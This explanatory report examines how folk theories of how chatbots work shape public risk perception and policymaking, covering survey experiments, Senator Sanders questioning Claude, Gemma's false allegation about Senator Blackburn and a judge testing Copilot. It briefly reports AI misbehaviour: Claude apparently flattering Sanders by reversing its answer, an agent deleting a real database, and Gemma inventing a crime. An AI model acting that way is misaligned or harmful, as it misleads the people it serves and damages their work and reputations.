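Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of people's views on AI policy. But everyone answered all the questions in one survey, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who wants AI slowed down because she dislikes technology companies may agree with any statement that makes AI sound harmful. The analysis also didn't include how people think AI works, so it can't connect folk theories to perceived risk.

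It can, however, help to explain why the description of an autonomous Corion didn't change support for bans. Suppose that the whole link between perceived risk and support for bans is causal. Then:

Expected change in support for bans = change in perceived harm × 0.59

For the first Corion experiment, this gives an expected effect of 0.28 × 0.59, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Pauketat and colleagues observed 0.12, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.25. For the fourth, the expected effect is about 0.06, and the observed effect was close to zero, with a margin of about ±0.10. Both results are compatible with no effect and with the small effect expected if fear fully carried over into policy views. The experiments therefore show only that a short description of one imaginary assistant doesn't change policy views much. They don't rule out that beliefs about autonomy affect those views.

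### When a theory makes AI seem harmless

A false belief can also make people worry too little, as Lin argues of the view that chatbots are mere parrots. The reasoning often goes something like this:

1. A chatbot works by predicting the next token.
2. Something that only predicts tokens can't plan, deceive or break into a computer.
3. So warnings about AI doing such things are science fiction.

The first step is roughly right about how the model generates text. The second doesn't follow, because the way a system produces its output does not limit what the output can do. When a product connects the model to other software, the predicted tokens can be commands. The Replit agent deleted a real database by issuing one. The database theory encourages people to dismiss AI risk in the same way.

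A person may also reason that a chatbot feels nothing, so it wants nothing and can't turn against anyone. But the misalignment that Anthropic and METR try to assess concerns what a model does and what its behaviour aims at. A model could pursue a harmful goal without any experience, much as a chess program pursues checkmate.

This is a good argument that dismissive theories could lead people to underestimate AI risk, but evidence that they do is harder to find. The Corion experiments may provide the best evidence, though the researchers mainly discuss them as evidence about threat. The experiments compared people who read that Corion was autonomous with people who read that it wasn't, and included no group that read nothing about autonomy. The gap in perceived harm could therefore mean that autonomy frightened people, that its absence reassured them, or both. If the gap came entirely from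 reassurance, the experiments measured the effect of a description that played down the AI.

A stronger version of the deflationary effect did not appear reliably. Pauketat and colleagues predicted that people who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient would be the least worried, but neither of the experiments that combined the two descriptions supported this. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the neutral wording also did not make readers detectably calmer about AI than the humanlike wording did.

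The "machine" video was accurate. It left viewers more positive about LLMs, but people can feel positive about a tool and still think it dangerous in the wrong hands, so this effect isn't clear evidence of deflation. If someone feared that a chatbot longed to escape, and relaxed after learning that its wistful tone came from training, her judgment probably improved.

A folk theory can also raise one fear about AI while lowering another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about harms in seven classes, including accidents, misuse, economic damage and threats to human existence. If thinking of a chatbot as autocomplete makes someone one point less afraid of losing control of AI and one point more afraid of its mistakes, a survey with only a general question about worry over AI will show no change.

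### The interface itself

Reading about AI is a poor substitute for using a chatbot for months. The obvious experiment would give people the same model with different interfaces, such as with and without a reasoning panel, and then ask how dangerous they think AI is for society. A search found no such experiment. The experiments on panels, streaming and personas mostly measured trust, agreement or impressions of the chatbot. The novices who became afraid after ChatGPT produced nonsense were interviewees, with no comparison group.

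*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* varied the name, picture and style of a chatbot that gave investment advice, then measured how risky people thought a financial decision was. It did not measure whether these changes affected people's views on whether AI threatens humanity.

The closest match is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which added warnings to real products. For two weeks, 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day used a browser extension in which a second model checked each answer from ChatGPT or Claude. In the first week, the extension recorded its findings without showing them. In the second, it displayed a label under each answer and flagged 44% of the answers for problems such as overconfidence, possibly made-up information, or talking as if the chatbot had feelings.

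| Average rating (1–5) | First week | Week with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give correct answers | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Concern about incorrect facts | 3.04 | 2.78 |
| Concern about harmful advice | 2.71 | 2.58 |
| Concern about manipulation | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Concern about bias | 3.13 | 2.78 |
| Concern about privacy | 3.22 | 2.71 |
| Concern about relying on AI too much | 2.91 | 2.98 |

Only the drop in perceived correctness was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms. They apparently saw faults in specific answers without becoming more worried about AI, and most of the concern ratings drifted downward. Some may have felt protected by the extension, like the participant who grew more comfortable trusting any answer it had not flagged.

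The warnings about humanlike talk were among the least welcome. Participants rated 42% of them helpful, compared with 80% of the warnings about overconfidence. Perhaps they already knew that the chatbot had no feelings and found the reminder pointless, or they disagreed with it.

This is weak evidence about whether these beliefs change the public's judgment of AI risk. Elangovan and colleagues had no comparison group without warnings in the second week, so anything else that changed between the two surveys could have affected the ratings. The concerns they measured were also all about using a chatbot, not about what AI might do to society. The study does show that people's view of a chatbot's answers can change while their general level of concern stays the same, which is a reason not to treat lower trust as a sign of greater fear.

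Without the right experiment, nobody can say whether reasoning panels and personas make the public overestimate or underestimate AI risk. A company that removed first-person language from its panel to calm people, or a regulator that required the change, would be acting on a guess. The lack of evidence doesn't suggest that there is no effect either, since there could be one that nobody has measured.

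The Corion results allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In the first experiment, a 63-point increase in perceived autonomy accompanied a half-point increase in perceived harm on a 7-point scale. If the relationship is proportional, a panel that made a chatbot seem 10 points more autonomous would raise perceived harm by less than a tenth of a point. The true figure could be well above this, because daily use might have a much larger effect than one reading, and people may care more about a chatbot they know than about Corion.

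An effect of that size would be hard to detect. For an experiment with two equal groups and the usual standards of evidence, a common rule of thumb is:

People needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations takes about 200 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. Cox and colleagues tested their scripted panels on 234 people divided among three groups. If they had also asked about the dangers of AI and found no difference, that would have been very weak evidence against effects this small.

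## Whether these beliefs reach policymakers

Many of the people who make laws about AI now use the same chatbots as the public. By August 2026, both chambers of the US Congress had approved chatbots for official work, and members and their staff were using AI to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

*Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) reports that Senator Angus King consulted Claude during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. King said that you have to be careful with Claude's analysis, "but for data, it's very useful". This is a folk theory too, and it may be backwards, because a reader can check an argument by following it but can't tell an invented figure from a real one just by looking. King's trust in the data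 was more justified if Claude had searched the web for the numbers.

A false belief distorts policy only if it changes what an official does, such as how she votes or what she writes into a rule. Politicians sometimes say things for effect, so an odd remark about AI is weak evidence that a false belief affected policy. Such an effect is more likely if the official adopted the position after encountering the chatbot, and if her stated reasons depend on the false belief.

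### The chatbot that "decided" to learn chemistry

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. He wrote that nobody had programmed it to do so, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and "we aren't ready".

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence was incorrect, as she recounts in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. She explained that no agent inside the chatbot decides anything, and that its training data contained plenty of text about chemistry. She was right about the first point, but her claim that every sentence was incorrect is too broad, because it's roughly true that nobody programmed ChatGPT to do chemistry. Its developers trained it on a vast body of text, and it gained some skill at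 chemistry as a result. Developers don't choose each ability in advance, which is still a fair reason for a senator to worry.

Other corrections introduced new errors. VICE's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* quotes a note Twitter users attached to the tweet. The note called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and said it does no actual learning. The first claim resembles one of Lin's six misconceptions, that LLMs are the average of the internet, but likely answers such as "yes", "no" and "ask your pharmacist" can't be averaged.

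VICE itself attributed the chatbot's knowledge of chemistry to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from the text in its prompt, but that knowledge comes mostly from training. It also compared a chatbot passing an exam to a computer with an open textbook, which is a version of the database theory. So people who read the corrections could have gone from overestimating the system to underestimating it.

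Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and knew that AI doesn't learn the way humans do. He accused his critics of trying to "terminology shame" policymakers out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted more regulation of AI companies. If Murphy was telling the truth, he never held the false belief, though some of his million or more followers may have taken the tweet literally.

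There is no sign that the tweet's theory shaped a decision. By 2026, Murphy was using Claude as a thesaurus and, according to Bobic and Larreal, calling for strict rules to protect children from loneliness, sexual abuse and self-harm. Chatbots can pose those dangers without deciding to teach themselves.

### A senator interviews Claude

On March 19, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders published a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude about privacy. *AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table* (Carvão, 2026) describes him at one end of a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. The video's caption, reposted in Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), calls what an AI agent says about the dangers of AI "shocking" and adds that it "should wake us up".

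Several of the questions contained part of the answer. Sanders asked what "would surprise the American people" about how AI collects information, and Claude replied that the facts would probably shock most Americans. When he asked about a moratorium on new data centers, Claude favoured a more targeted approach, with strict rules on collecting and using data. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules, and asked again. This time Claude agreed, telling him "You're absolutely right, Senator" and saying it had been "naive about the political reality."

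Critics on both left and right made similar complaints. The conservative site RedState, in *'Old Man Yells at Claude'* (2026), wrote that Sanders treated generated responses almost like sworn testimony. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders "Interviewed" A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* called Claude's reversal sycophancy and pointed out that its answers confused AI companies with data brokers and advertisers. Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models, so a law written for data brokers might not apply to it.

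The reversal is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because Sanders had added a premise that had some basis. International Business Times UK reports that an investment firm and OpenAI's president had announced $100 million for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation. A sensible adviser might also change her recommendation if she learned that her first choice had no chance of passing.

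Separating flattery from a response to the argument requires asking the same question and changing only who asks it. Gizmodo reports that one X user tried this. Claude told "Sanders" that companies collect data on a huge scale, but told "Donald Trump" that the collection was mostly harmless. This is a better test than the video, but it is a single comparison, and the answers would have varied somewhat even if the name had stayed the same. Techdirt also interviewed Claude, after telling it that the article would call such interviews silly, and got answers that criticised Sanders. Techdirt admitted that these answers were worth no more than the ones Sanders got.

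Some people defended the substance. Gizmodo called it "a bit much" to present Claude's answers as inside information, but thought Sanders had a point about companies collecting and selling people's data. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), judged Claude "actually pretty good on the issues". Techdirt accepted that the privacy questions were real but insisted that a chatbot's agreement is no evidence of anything. Claude's answers are indeed not evidence of what Anthropic does, but its claims about browsing histories may still be true, and an expert like Schneier can check them.

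Claude didn't give Sanders his policy, since he had endorsed a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025, before the video appeared, citing jobs and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Six days after the video appeared, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill. Neither the announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nor the text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentions anything that Claude generated. The bill's findings quote people, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity and Elon Musk, who compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

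Sanders therefore used the video to promote a position he already held. The video may have changed the minds of some of its two million viewers, but nobody has measured that. The bill had little chance of passing, as the Associated Press noted when he introduced it, though Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June.

Sanders told NOTUS, which first published Bobic and Larreal's article, that he talked to Claude because "you can't understand what you're talking about" without getting a sense of the technology. He had also put his questions to human AI researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If Sanders's fears have a source outside his own politics, it is more likely to be those conversations than Claude.

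### Reading bias from a chatbot's answers

Two Republican officials drew conclusions about the companies behind the models, and in both cases something happened as a result.

In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google about Gemma, its model for developers. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a false allegation that involved a nonexistent state trooper, gave the wrong year for her campaign and included links to news stories that didn't exist. Blackburn argued that this was defamation rather than a harmless "hallucination", and that it was part of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives.

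Blackburn claimed that Gemma's false accusation was harmful and that it came from bias, and only the second claim depends on why Gemma produced it. A false accusation of a crime can ruin someone whether it comes from bias or from a model filling in a plausible scandal. Showing bias takes more evidence than one answer about one senator. Researchers would have to ask the same question several times about each of many politicians from both parties, then compare how often the model invents a crime between the parties.

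Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025). It then removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, as Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports. Google made that decision, rather than policymakers, and the fabricated allegations alone were reason enough for it.

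In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta asking whether they had trained their chatbots to distort historical facts, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. His evidence was the chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that the chatbots had allegedly put Trump last and that Bailey threatened a claim for deceptive business practices.

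The ranking is poor evidence that anyone trained the chatbots to distort their answers. One of the five names had to come last, and models that learned from much the same text may well put the same name there. Still, Bailey asked in his letters for information about training, which is the kind of evidence that could settle the matter. A company can steer a chatbot's politics, as the changes to Grok's instructions showed.

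Of the cases involving elected officials, this one comes closest to a folk theory prompting the use of legal power. But Bailey may have wanted to pressure these companies anyway and found a convenient answer to quote, and the letters would look the same in either case.

### What surveys have asked officials

Anecdotes about a few famous politicians can't show what officials in general believe. The largest survey here is already dated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

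| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

ChatGPT may have frightened the officials, but the news also changed a great deal that year, and Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences. They asked what AI would do to jobs, privacy or democracy, and which policies would help, but not how officials thought AI worked. The survey therefore can't show whether a folk theory contributed to the shift.

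Of the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, similarly found that only 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Both results are self-ratings, so they measure confidence rather than knowledge.

An even earlier survey suggests that party and lobbying matter more to legislators than their beliefs about how AI works. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices, about 2%. Combining the replies with case studies of state laws, they found that the parties cooperated at first, partly because neither yet owned the issue and both deferred to academic experts. Cooperation faded as AI became tied to subjects the parties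 already disagreed on and as lobbyists became more organised. The survey is weak evidence by itself because so few offices replied, but the case studies support the same conclusion.

Newer polls are small or ask about other things. In March 2026, forty Ohio legislators answered an anonymous poll, and most said they used AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). In a survey early in 2026, 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules (Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026).

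None of these findings concerns how a chatbot produces an answer. No published experiment seems to have given legislators, their staff or regulators different accounts of how an AI works and then asked them to judge a bill. The experiments on the general public can't replace one, because officials get briefings, answer to parties and have to defend their votes. A cheap first step would be to add Searchlight's multiple-choice question to the next poll of congressional aides.

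### How a misconception gets into a rule

Written rules have an advantage over speeches as evidence because they have to include reasons and instructions. Lin examined the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and two psychology associations, the APS and the APA, as they stood in April 2026.

| Wording in the policy | Misconception Lin connects it to | What Lin thinks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LLM text can be "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" (APS) | Just autocomplete | Tools, retrieval and checking against sources |
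| Training that stops at a certain date may leave knowledge incomplete (SAGE, APS) | The average of the internet | Products that look up current information |
| LLMs may reproduce chunks of existing text (SAGE, APS) | Only memorised text | Borrowed ideas and structure, which are harder to spot |
| The organisation running the AI "will likely have access" to what people enter (APA) | Remembers everything | Differences in what each product stores, and who can see it |
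| LLMs cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking" (SAGE, APS) | No understanding at all | Which tasks, and how well the system does them |

Some of these readings are strained. LLMs can generate text that sounds right but is scientifically wrong, and someone who fully understood how they work would still warn authors about it. The APA's warning is also decent advice for a psychologist about to paste a patient's notes into an AI product, even if some products keep less user data than others.

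The sentence about creative and critical thinking is a better example. It presents a contested claim about the nature of these systems as fact, in a document meant to govern conduct. Lin's own examples make the claim look doubtful. In one, AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by an LLM, improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems.

But it's hard to find a requirement that depends on the misconception. The policies require authors to disclose their use of AI, verify citations and protect confidential material, and Lin approves of all three. Someone who thought LLMs were highly creative might want disclosure even more. The rules have also had little visible effect. Lin cites an analysis in which roughly 70% of journals had adopted an AI policy, yet AI-assisted writing kept rising and few authors disclosed it. Such writing was about as common in journals with a policy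 as in those without.

Misconceptions could do more damage where a rule determines who pays. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin also discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. Had the tribunal accepted it, the airline would have avoided liability because of an exaggerated idea of the chatbot's independence. Some people may hold that idea, judging by the survey answers about responsibility that Eom and colleagues collected.

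### A judge questions Copilot

The clearest example of an official relying on a chatbot's description of itself is *In re Weber* (2024), a case in a New York court that handles wills and trusts. A beneficiary accused a trustee of mismanaging a holiday property. The beneficiary's expert witness had used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to cross-check an estimate of the damages, but he couldn't remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

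The judge used three of the court's computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 in a certain fund would have grown to, and got answers of about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Copilot replied "you bet" when asked if it was reliable, but it recommended checking in all three replies. The judge concluded from these replies that Copilot's developers "recognize the need for its supervision" by a trained person.

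Repeating the calculation was a sound test. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the judge saw directly that Copilot doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Asking Copilot about itself was a much worse test, because a chatbot whose replies described it as accurate would have passed. Developers do influence such replies through training and standing instructions, so the judge had some basis for the inference about Microsoft. But a cautious phrase can also come from similar phrases in a model's training text, and Microsoft's documentation would have been a better source for Microsoft's views.

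The judge also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing on it to decide whether experts in the field generally accept the method behind it. Copilot's description of itself probably didn't decide this ruling, because the judge had other grounds: the varying answers, an expert who couldn't explain his tool, and no evidence that the tool was reliable. It certainly didn't decide the case, because the judge had already rejected the expert's figures for ordinary mistakes, such as starting the calculation more than three years too early, and had found no misconduct that would require damages.

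### Hearings and briefings

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Rep. Dave Min's office, reproduces a news account of a roundtable that a House subcommittee held in April 2026. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

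McGuire's wording suggests a machine with a conscience. Correcting that theory might not change his view, because a model that refuses an order because training made refusals likely would be just as much of a problem for a commander. Atkinson's reassurance didn't lead him to dismiss the subject. The roundtable made no decisions, and many members were reacting to Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, rather than to anything that came from an interface.

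Policymakers also get ideas about AI from campaigners. The British MP who opened a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked the author of a book about superintelligence and two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, for help in preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A false belief in such a speech would more likely come from the briefing than from anything the MP had seen in an AI product's interface.

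Dismissive language also appears in official briefings. A memo from the North Dakota Legislature describes an LLM as "a giant statistical-prediction machine" that repeatedly predicts the next word. That is a fair description of how an LLM produces text, and a legislator could take it to mean that there is nothing to worry about. But the memo then explains artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a human can, so its readers learn that some people expect much more from these machines.
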